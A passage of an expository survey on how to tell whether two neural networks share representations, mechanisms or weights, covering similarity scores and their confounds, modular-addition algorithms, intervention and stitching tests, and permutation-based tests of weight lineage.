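The network trained on images marked with a pixel classified them perfectly but performed near chance without the pixel. The ordinary network ignored the pixel. Dujmović and colleagues ran similar experiments with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in macaques and humans. For the macaque comparison, they used a patch of 5 × 5 pixels.

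| Compared with | How they placed the marks | RSA score on marked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | To follow that network's distances | About as high as between two ordinary networks |
| Macaque cortex | To follow the distances in the recordings | As high as for an ordinary network |
| Human cortex | By hand, with related categories close together | As high as for an ordinary network |

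Scores were much lower when the positions did not follow these patterns, even though the networks still relied entirely on the marks. All the networks in the VGG-16 comparison started from the same pretrained weights, but if those weights had produced the match, the other placements should have matched too.

The human result is the most worrying for ordinary research. In the other experiments, the researchers tuned the positions to produce a match, which is unlikely to happen by accident. For the human data, they followed only the hierarchy of categories, placing animals near people and faces near faces. Many real features follow a similar hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for example, are more alike in shape, colour and texture than either is to a ship. This does not show that a confound produced any published match. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be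 problematic*, a workshop paper on the same effect, suggests that confounds could explain why networks with high RSA scores fail to reproduce most results from psychological experiments on vision.

### What a geometry leaves out

Whether the pixel network and the ordinary network have the same representation depends on what gives internal states their content. On the philosophical view called holism, the content comes from the states' relations to one another, so two systems with the same geometry represent things in the same way by definition. Externalists hold that content depends on relations to things in the world, so a network that registers the position of a pixel and one that registers the shape of a bird represent different things. Dujmović and colleagues argue that even a holist has to accept that the match can disappear with a different set of images. Holism also doesn't support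 the inference to a shared mechanism, because it concerns what the states represent and not the steps that produce them.

Another objection to RSA is that its results depend on the choice of distance. The activity patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are 3.7 units apart in a straight line but perfectly correlated, so a distance based on correlation is zero. The straight-line distance is relevant if later layers respond to the overall level of activity, while the correlation is more relevant if they respond only to the relative pattern. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing at least part of the mechanism, which makes RSA a poor way to discover it.

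RSA also compares activity at a single stage, so even a perfect match at one layer does not show how each system produced that activity or what it does afterwards. Researchers can narrow the possibilities with inputs on which rival mechanisms should give different results, for example by moving the pixel to the position for another category.

### Features that dominate the score

A score can mislead even without planted marks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to determine the easy feature, while the hard one required a highly nonlinear calculation. The network reported both perfectly on new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only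 about 5%.

A rough calculation shows how this affects linear CKA. Suppose each feature has its own direction in the network's activity, and ignore the rest of the variance. The network's CKA with one that represents only the easy feature is 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.05²), or 0.995. Its CKA with one that represents only the hard feature is 0.05/√(0.5² + 0.05²), or 0.10. The scores make the network look nearly identical to the first and very different from the second, although it has one of its two tasks in common with each.

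Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. In some cases, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained only on easier tasks than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks. The most prominent part of a representation need not be the part that matters for the task, as with the number embeddings whose matching spikes did not make remainders readable.

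They give two main reasons for the bias. First, networks tend to learn easy features early, and features learned early account for more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Second, hard features can have several representations that no linear map can convert into one another. Their example is XOR, and networks A and B show how this happens. Each merges two inputs that the other keeps apart, and the lost distinction can't be recovered from the merged representation.

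In the extreme case, homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so two systems could carry out corresponding steps while their internal states looked unrelated. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that efficiency may be one reason real networks use more readable representations. Even so, a low similarity score is weak evidence that two models compute different things.

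### Similarity between models that cannot solve the problem

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 problems, 200 each from mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main sample was 14 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They recorded activity at the last token of each question and averaged the scores over all 91 pairs of models.

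| Comparison | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |

Untrained models have random weights and no method for solving any of these problems, yet they were more alike than the trained ones. Usama and Chang attribute this to their shared transformer design. The questions probably contribute too, because questions that have many words in common should produce similar activity even in a random network.

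The article uses the standard CKA formula, without a correction for the bias that comes from wide layers and few inputs. It says that subtracting each unit's average and checking with neighbour overlap reduce the problem, but the standard formula already includes that subtraction and is still biased. On the 201 hardest problems, layers of 3,000 units filled with unrelated, isotropic noise would score about 0.94, higher than any score in the table. The chance level for real activity is lower, but the article doesn't report it.

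The neighbour overlaps are far above chance. With k = 5, the overlap expected by chance is below 1% across all 800 problems and about 2.5% across the 201 hardest. Both measures rank the comparisons in the same order, so the bias in CKA is unlikely to explain the main findings, though the exact CKA values are not very reliable.

The link between CKA and difficulty is less general than the averages suggest. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Adding two models of about 70 billion weights did not change the overall pattern.

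Usama and Chang conclude that models process questions similarly but reason differently. Their main evidence is that CKA fell from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 after the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. But the same article reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. Even if the drop is real, inferring different reasoning from a low score is no safer than inferring the same reasoning from a high one, as the networks with hard tasks showed. The comparison with untrained models is more persuasive because the resemblance there cannot reflect a common method of solving the problems.

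### Two ways to add on a clock face

When only the outputs match, the mechanisms can differ even more. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so with twelve hours, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers and described two algorithms. Both place the numbers evenly around a circle, as word embeddings do with the months. If there were twelve numbers, the number t would have the coordinates (cos 30t°, sin 30t°).

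The clock algorithm adds 1 and 3 as follows:

1. Place 1 at 30°, or (0.87, 0.5), and 3 at 90°, or (0, 1).
2. Add the angles to get 120°, or (−0.5, 0.87). This requires multiplying coordinates. The horizontal one, for example, is 0.87 × 0 − 0.5 × 1.
3. Score each possible answer by how well its direction agrees with the result. The answer 4, at 120°, gets 1, while 3 and 5 get 0.87.

The pizza algorithm starts from the same two points but does not multiply them:

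1. Average the points to get (0.43, 0.75), which lies inside the circle, at an angle of 60° and a distance of 0.87 from the centre.
2. Double the angle and keep the distance, which gives (−0.43, 0.75), at 120°.
3. Score each possible answer as before. The answer 4 gets 0.87, while 3 and 5 get 0.75.

Doubling the angle brings together pairs with the same sum. For example, 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their average lies at 240°, directly opposite the average of 1 and 3 at 60°. Doubling 240° gives 480°, which is the same direction as 120°, or twice 60°. All pairs with the same sum fall into two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name.

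In general, if w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less certain about numbers that are far apart on the circle.

| Numbers to add | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 11 | 1 | 0 |

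The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre. The centre has no direction, so the pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of 0. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close to it. Trained networks compensate by combining several circles on which the numbers appear in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

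The scores behind a network's answers can show which algorithm it uses, even when the correct answers alone cannot. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed. Attention controls how much information passes between tokens, and if it is fixed, the network can average the two numbers there but not multiply them. They measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the difference between the inputs, on a scale from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for none. The result was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network, as expected of the pizza algorithm, and 0.85 for the standard one, closer to the clock algorithm. After they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so a wrong account of a mechanism can fit quite well.

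### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies that the remainders after division by 7 and 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be on both the list 3, 10, 17, and so on, and the list 10, 23, 36, and so on. The only number up to 90 on both lists is 10.

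A network can do something similar without exact remainders. Each of its circles favours a set of numbers that includes the right answer, and the sets overlap strongly only at that answer. McCracken and colleagues showed that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. They found this pattern in standard transformers, transformers with fixed attention, and simpler networks. They compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that run the same search procedure but store their data differently.

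Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice. They examined the values entering the first layer of units after attention, including in two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both, the values formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle expected if the network had already added the angles. Two directions explained over 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two types differed only slightly, though the difference was statistically significant.

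These are separate arguments. McCracken and colleagues choose a more general description, under which it doesn't matter whether a network multiplies or averages. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the factual claim that standard transformers average too. The disc is strong evidence for that claim at the layer they examined, but it doesn't by itself explain why the two networks' output scores depended on the inputs in such different ways.

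Whether the two types of network share a mechanism therefore depends partly on the level of detail:

| What one compares | Fixed attention and standard attention |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Same |
| General strategy of combining several circles | Same |
| Geometry entering the first layer after attention | Nearly the same |
| Effect of the inputs' difference on the scores | Different |

Mechanisms can also be compared in more detail than any row of this table gives. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the layer's outputs for every input, which confirmed that the layer doubles the angle but didn't show how. Two networks could both double angles and do it in different ways.

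The right level of description depends on its purpose. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we need to know whether it averages, because averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. If we only want to know whether the network uses periodic features, the general strategy is enough. But a loose enough description fits every network that solves the task, just as "breaks down penicillin" fits both the serine and the zinc β-lactamases. A claim of shared mechanism is therefore informative only if a network could solve the task without using that mechanism.

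### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Cao and Yamins have a general reply to such examples, the contravariance principle. According to *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), a harder task has fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar. Addition with 59 numbers may allow several algorithms, but recognizing objects in any position and light may allow very few. A match on the harder task would then be better evidence of a common mechanism.

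The principle mostly concerns the prior odds that two networks share a mechanism. If a task has 100 equally likely solutions, two independently trained networks that both solve it will use the same one 1% of the time. If it has only two equally likely solutions, they will do so 50% of the time. As with XOR, matching answers add no further evidence in either case. The difference comes entirely from the number of solutions, which is usually unknown.

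Yamins and Nayebi turned part of this idea into theorems. Suppose that at two neighbouring layers, weighted sums plus constants can convert one network's activity exactly into the other's. Between the layers, each unit introduces a bend: it outputs zero if its total is negative, and the total itself otherwise. Weighted sums cannot create or remove a bend, so the bends that affect the task must occur in the same places in both networks. This forces individual units to match, apart from their order and scale:

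share of matching units ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of units in the first network's layer, and m is the smallest number of bending units the layer needs to solve the task. If the task needs 90 units and the layer has 100, at least 90% must match. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task still needs 90, the guarantee falls to 9%. A further theorem is that, for small enough networks and hard enough tasks, a match at the last layer implies matches at all earlier layers.

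The mimic effect does not contradict the principle, because the networks trained on marked images had solved a much easier task than the ordinary network and failed without the marks. The principle applies only if both systems solve the same hard task, which one has to check on inputs without shortcuts. This is difficult with ordinary photographs because nobody knows all the shortcuts they contain.

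The XOR networks show that small size is not enough either. Networks A and B each have two hidden units and could not compute XOR with one, but they still work differently. Yamins and Nayebi can reply that a task with only four inputs is too easy for their theorems to apply. The results of Lampinen and colleagues are a bigger problem for a simple version of the principle, because networks represented hard features less consistently than easy ones. The hard features were those that require a nonlinear calculation, which can increase the number of solutions, and difficulty supports an inference to shared mechanism only if it rules solutions out.

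The language-model results are mixed. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics was the exception because few methods work there, so successful models have to use similar ones. This explanation fits the principle, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Across all subjects, pairs of models were less alike when both were right (a CKA of 0.897) than when both were wrong (0.959). That doesn't refute the principle, which doesn't cover models that fail. A fair test would compare only successful models, on tasks that differ in how many solutions they allow.

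The size of current models is a bigger obstacle to applying the principle to them. The theorems are strongest for networks with little spare capacity, and large models probably have far more units than most single tasks need. Training pressures might offset some of this. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, having to withstand errors in the weights fixed the hidden geometry even when there were more units than necessary. But m is unknown for most of what a large language model does, so success on a hard task raises the odds of a shared mechanism by an amount nobody can yet calculate. Interventions on both models test the mechanism more directly.

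## Tests of whether two models share a mechanism

Similarity scores compare the models' activity without changing it, so they cannot show which parts of that activity each model uses. An intervention can, because it changes one part and leaves the rest alone. To compare two models, researchers look for a variable that both seem to compute, change it in each, and check whether the outputs change in the same way.

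### Changing the same variable in two models

Suppose that two networks add three numbers, x, y and z, using units that only add:

- Network C has two hidden units, which hold x + y and z. The output unit adds them.
- Network D has three hidden units, which hold x + y, x and y + z. The output unit adds the last two and ignores the first.

Both networks always give the right total, and both have a hidden unit that holds x + y. The test of whether they use it has three steps:

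1. Run both networks on 2, 3 and 4. The unit holds 5, and the output is 9.
2. Run both on 6, 1 and 8, and record what the unit holds, which is 7.
3. Run both on 2, 3 and 4 again, but replace the 5 with the 7.

| | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Output for 2, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Output after the replacement | 11 | 9 |

Network C uses the unit and network D does not, so they work differently even though they give the same output for every possible input. The size of the effect also matters, since a third network that averaged the two routes would output 10.

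*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as the usual names for this kind of replacement. The new value comes from a real input, but the resulting combination of values may never occur naturally. In XOR network A, for example, one could copy the first hidden unit's value from a run on 0, 0 into a run on 1, 1. One hidden unit would then indicate that both inputs are 1, and the other that neither is. A network's behavior in such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

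If two networks respond differently to the same replacement of a variable, they use that variable differently. If they respond alike, they share the steps that follow the variable, but they may have computed it differently. One might add x and y, while the other looks up the sum in a stored table.

### Variables spread over many units

In large networks, a variable is often spread across many units. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of a layer's activity that gathers the candidate variable into a few coordinates. It swaps those coordinates between two inputs, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, measured on inputs not used to learn the rotation.

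This search can find a match even when the model doesn't use the proposed mechanism. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with more flexible maps. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm if any reversible map is allowed. They also tested language models on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", which should end with "Anna". A flexible enough map gave a perfect matching score even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

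Restricting the search to rotations or other linear maps makes it less permissive, but its results can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", to which one unit is added. The unit encodes whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but no other part of the model uses its output, so the model behaves exactly as before. A search can still find a variable through which the subject's gender seems to control the verb.

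As an invented example, suppose the new unit g is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", another unit n is −1 for a singular subject, and the model outputs "are" whenever n is positive. The search rotates these two units by 45°, so that one coordinate is (g + n)/√2 and the other is (n − g)/√2. Copying the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, then rotating back, raises n from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". The swap changed the output by moving information from g, which the model doesn't use, into n, which it does.

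Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear maps to find such parasite features in real models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a model. The search therefore needs a null baseline, just as similarity scores do. One can run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and on a variable irrelevant to the model's task. If the search does nearly as well there, its success on the variable of interest is weak evidence that the model uses it.

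### Moving a variable from one model to another

A more direct test is to transfer the variable between the models. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns a rotation for each model that separates the activity relevant to its behaviour from the rest, then replaces the relevant activity in one model with that from the other. If a model that has counted seven objects receives activity from one that has counted four, it should continue as if it had counted four. Grant reports the result for whichever direction of transfer works worst.

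The models in the main experiments read 1 to 20 object tokens, then a signal, and had to produce the same number of response tokens. Transfer worked well between recurrent networks that started from different random weights. It worked poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer, although their hidden activity appeared fairly similar under CKA and RSA. A recurrent network carries its count forward from token to token, whereas earlier work had shown that these transformers recompute the count at every step. Changing the transformer's activity at one step therefore does not have the lasting effect it has in the recurrent network.

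Without that earlier work, the poor transfer would be harder to interpret, because it could have meant only that the search for a rotation failed. Good transfer also has a weakness as evidence, since Grant notes that the method does not guarantee that the swapped part is free of irrelevant activity.

Grant also fine-tuned copies of one language model to produce either toxic or harmless text. Transfer worked better between two toxic copies than between a toxic copy and a harmless one. All the copies inherited weights from the same model, so this difference arose despite a shared origin.

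### Model stitching

Stitching joins the early layers of one model, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, through a small trainable map, usually linear. Researchers freeze both models and train only the map, then measure how well the combined model does the task. If it does at least as well as the receiver alone, they call the two models compatible at that layer. Many researchers had taken compatibility as a sign that the models capture similar information.

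Networks C and D show why that inference is unsafe. Network C's output unit needs x + y and z. A linear map can take x + y from network D's hidden layer and calculate z as x + (y + z) − (x + y). The stitched network always gives the correct output, even though it uses a unit that network D does not use to compute its own output.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that trained networks can be compatible even when they rely on entirely different information. In one experiment, one network (the sender) had learned to classify plain patches of colour, and the other (the receiver) had learned to read grey handwritten digits. Smith and colleagues trained and tested the map between the networks on colour patches, each colour standing for one digit. The receiver alone read digits with 99% accuracy. The stitched network classified the patches with 100%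 accuracy at every layer they tried, although the patches contained no digits.

They then replaced the sender with noise. For each class, they chose a random point, scattered samples around it, and fed the samples through a trained map into a receiver that classifies photographs with 76% accuracy. The stitched network sorted the noise into its classes with 97% accuracy when the noise entered before the receiver's third block of layers, and with 100% accuracy when it entered at later layers. In another test, they joined a photograph network to the final layer of a birdsong network. The combination classified photographs with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network had 78% accuracy on its own task.

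Stitching probably works here because the map only has to move each cluster of activity to a place where the receiving network outputs the right label. When Smith and colleagues made the clusters of noise overlap more, accuracy fell. They also successfully stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8.

A failed stitch isn't clear evidence that the models differ, either. Training may not have found a good map between them, or the sending model may do its own task too badly to form distinct clusters.

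Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter version:

1. Start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the sender's activity at the join is almost the same as for a real photograph.
2. Show the adjusted image to the receiver, and train the map to reproduce the receiver's own response to it.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary photographs.

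The map will work in the third step if both models rely on the same features, because the receiver should then respond to the adjusted image much as it does to the photograph. If they rely on different features, the receiver's responses to the two images will usually be unrelated, and the map will fail.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a sender trained on images in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. Ordinary stitching into a normally trained network still showed high similarity in the deep layers, whereas under the stricter version similarity soon fell to chance. The test has worked on several image-recognition designs, but they point out that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check it against.

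### Inputs outside the training distribution

Unusual inputs can show that two models use different mechanisms, without access to their internal activity. For example, removing the added pixels showed which image networks relied on them. The inputs have to break a correlation that held throughout training, because more examples like the training data would not show whether the models share a mechanism.

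Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which ink hue correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when Khanzadeh and colleagues edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based label 26% of the time, as often as labels based on hue alone do.

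Their method for choosing such edits starts with a list of accounts that fit the observations. It repeatedly picks an edit for which these accounts predict different responses, checks how the network responds, and discards the accounts that were wrong. Once no permitted edit can distinguish the remaining accounts, they all correctly predict the network's response to every permitted edit. Reaching this point took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

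The guarantee holds only if a correct account was on the list. If a network bypasses a unit that every account relies on, as network D bypasses x + y, the guarantee can fail without warning. Twenty additional random interventions revealed the failure of 69% of the guarantees that covered such a unit.

Tests of this kind are better at revealing differences than at establishing a shared mechanism. Two models may fail in the same way for different reasons, and networks C and D agree on all inputs. Different outputs do not prove different mechanisms either, since two models might use the same method but apply it with different precision to unfamiliar inputs.

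### Comparing whole sets of implementations

Most of these tests require a guess about what the models compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tries to establish whether two models use the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. It defines an interpretation as an algorithmic account that fits a model's computation at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

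Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, generates a sample:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
2. Take two versions of the first model and one of the second. Check whether the first model's two versions are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second model, judging closeness by how well linear maps convert one representation into the other.
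3. Do the same with the roles reversed, and repeat both comparisons n times.
4. Count how often versions of the same model were closer, and call this s. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models use the same algorithm, versions of the same model should be closer only about half the time. With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons, so s would be about 100 and the score about 1. If versions of the same model were closer in 190 of the 200, the score would be 0.1.

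Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, converted them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sorted the list, and two relied on counting. Variants of the same program scored high when compared with one another. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01.

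They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Earlier studies had found that the two families complete such sentences using different components. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them.

That agreement is encouraging, but the families also differ in design and training data, which could make their representations differ even if the algorithm were the same. Using the method also requires knowing which components can be safely altered, and for the language models that information came from the earlier studies. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary text prediction with its naming of parts of speech, the score was 0.48, higher than the average between different sorting programs. Both tasks used the same network, which may partly explain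 the higher score.

Their theorems relate the distance between two interpretations to the distance between representations, but assume that the models' outputs are close and that representations preserve the relevant differences. If an interpretation is so general that very different networks implement it, similar representations provide little evidence about whether two interpretations are equivalent.

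### A transformer and a Mamba model

Other researchers have looked directly for the same parts in different architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) compared a small Pythia transformer with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba has no attention and instead updates a running state as it reads tokens in order. Both models had the same tokenizer and training text.

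Individual units in the two models showed almost no correspondence. Wang and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each Pythia feature, they found the feature in the other model whose activity correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
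|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia model, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than changing the random start. However, Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba and only about 295,000 in the other Pythia model. A larger pool makes a close match more likely, so the table may understate the effect of architecture. The closest matches were also mostly simple features, such as those that respond to one particular token. The comparison is correlational and does not show that the two models use the features in the same way.

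The second part of the study used interventions. If a text contains "Harry Potter smiled" and later "Harry" again, a language model tends to predict "Potter". Transformers often do this with two attention components called heads. The first records at "Potter" that the previous word was "Harry". The second, called an induction head, finds that record when "Harry" appears again and raises the probability of "Potter".

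Wang and colleagues traced the same behaviour in Mamba by replacing activity along selected paths with activity from altered text. The running state in layer 17 had the largest effect. A local operation combines the two words of the name, and the result enters the state one token late, at "smiled". They also saw this delay in an early look at another task, and do not know what purpose the delay serves.

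The two models share a mechanism at the level of storing a word with its predecessor and retrieving it later. They differ in where they write the information and in the components that do it. The interventions support the account of Mamba, but the comparison with transformers relies on earlier descriptions of transformer circuits, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only qualitative.

### Networks that predict protein folds

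Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, intervened in the same way on ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, three networks that predict protein structures. The central part of each network has 48 blocks of layers and keeps one representation for every amino acid and another for every pair of amino acids.

The main experiment used two local shapes. One is a pair of helices joined by a turn, and the other is a hairpin, which is two side-by-side strands joined by a short loop. Lu and colleagues took the model's activity for a region that folds into one shape, copied it to a region of another protein that folds into the other shape, and checked the predicted structure. Replacing both representations in every block worked in about 4,000 of 10,000 attempts. They then repeated the successful cases one block at a time.

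In all three networks, replacing the representation of single amino acids worked only in the early blocks, and replacing the representation of pairs worked only much later. According to Lu and colleagues, chemical information such as electric charge first passes from the amino acids to the pairs, and then the pair representation comes to encode distances.

| Evidence | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
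| Copying activity between proteins | The same early and late stages in all three networks | Causal |
| Blocking the route from amino acids to pairs in early blocks | Few or no hairpins in ESMFold, and fewer in the other two | Causal |
| Adding opposite charges to two neighbouring helices in early blocks | Hairpins form in all three | Causal |
| Reducing the encoded distances in middle and late blocks | Hairpins form in all three | Causal |
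| Copying converted pair activity into ESMFold | Success peaks at about 15% from OpenFold and 10% from Boltz-1, against 22% from ESMFold itself | Causal |
| Reading distances with linear probes | Probes explain about 90% of the variance in late blocks | Correlational |
| CKA with ESMFold in middle and late blocks | Above 0.8 for OpenFold and 0.7 for Boltz-1 | Correlational |
| Fitting a linear conversion into ESMFold's activity | Explains about 90% of the variance for OpenFold and 75% for Boltz-1 | Correlational |

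The transfer between networks resembles stitching, but it avoids the problem that a stitching layer can simply learn which activity leads to the desired output. Lu and colleagues fitted the conversion only to match the two networks' activity and did not reward it for producing hairpins.

The causal evidence supports a shared two-stage organization, but not identical steps. In Boltz-1, for example, information passes from the amino acid representations to the pair representations only in a separate module before the main blocks. The designs are also not independent, since OpenFold reimplements AlphaFold 2 and Boltz-1 follows AlphaFold 3. The experiments cover only small local shapes, so whether the same stages govern the arrangement of a whole fold remains untested. Some interventions also produced physically unrealistic proteins.

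### Ranking the tests

The table lists the tests roughly by how strongly a pass supports a shared mechanism, strongest first. The order assumes that researchers check the results on new inputs and against suitable controls.

| Test | Result against a shared mechanism | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Change several matching variables in both models | The same changes affect the outputs differently | That the models compute those variables in the same way |
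| Transfer a variable between models in both directions | The receiving model does not behave as predicted, although transfers within each model work | That the transfer moved only the intended variable |
| Trace the paths behind one behaviour in both models | Different steps prove necessary | That other behaviours use the same steps |
| Compare sets of variants with Congruity | Versions of the same model are consistently closer to each other | Which algorithm the models share, or that linear similarity captured every difference |
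| Stitch with inputs that the sender cannot tell apart | Agreement falls to chance | That the steps before and after the join match |
| Test unusual inputs | The models make different errors | That similar errors have the same cause |
| Stitch in the ordinary way | Failure despite good training, which is weak evidence | That the models use the same information |

Passing these tests supports a shared mechanism only at a stated level of description, such as "both models add x and y first" or "both pass chemical information to pairs before working out distances". It does not show whether the models share an origin, because two networks that separately learned network C's method would pass every test in the table, and so would network C and an exact copy of it.

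## Tests of whether one model's weights derive from another's

An exact copy of a network computes the same function as a separately trained network that works the same way, so we can tell them apart only by a neutral detail, such as the order of the hidden units. Swapping the two hidden units of XOR network A, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes.

The units in a layer of size h can be arranged in h! possible orders, or h × (h − 1) × ... × 1. Each layer of 14,336 hidden units in the language model Llama 3.1-8B has more than 10^53,000 possible orders. Two models that started from separate random weights would share an order only by chance, however similar their data and tasks. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order, because further training adjusts each unit's weights without rearranging the units.

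### The order test

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which is true if the models started from separate random weights. The test also relies on a symmetry assumption about at least one of the models, which has two parts:

- The random start favours no position. Shuffling the hidden units of a freshly initialized network gives another network that was equally likely.
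- Training ignores position. Shuffling the units before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards.

If both parts of the assumption hold, shuffling the finished model's units gives a model that training was equally likely to produce. Common training methods meet the assumption, though a method that gave unit 1 a higher learning rate than unit 2 would not.

The simplest version of the test measures the distance between the two models' weights, then shuffles one model's units 99 times and measures the distance each time. If the real distance is the smallest of the 100, the p-value is 0.01. Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a great many shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version:

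1. Take the same layer from both models, and describe each hidden unit by its incoming weights or by its activity on a set of inputs.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every unit in one model with every unit in the other. It is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
3. Find the one-to-one matching of units with the highest total similarity.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the units' positions and their partners' positions:

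r = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit i and its partner. The p-value is the probability of getting an r at least this high if all orders are equally likely.

With five units, there are 120 possible orders, few enough to count by hand.

| Partners of units 1 to 5 | Σ dᵢ² | r | Probability of an r this high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 120 (0.8%) |
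| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 5 in 120 (4.2%) |
| 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 26 | −0.3 | 89 in 120 (74%) |

If copies always matched perfectly, a perfect match in this small layer would have a likelihood ratio of 120. It would raise the probability that one model is a copy from 10% to about 93%. Real layers have thousands of units, and a model has many layers. One can shuffle the units of each layer separately, so under the null hypothesis the p-values from different layers are independent and can be combined. Even with five units per layer, chance would produce a perfect match in every layer of a 32-layer model about once in 3 × 10^66 attempts.

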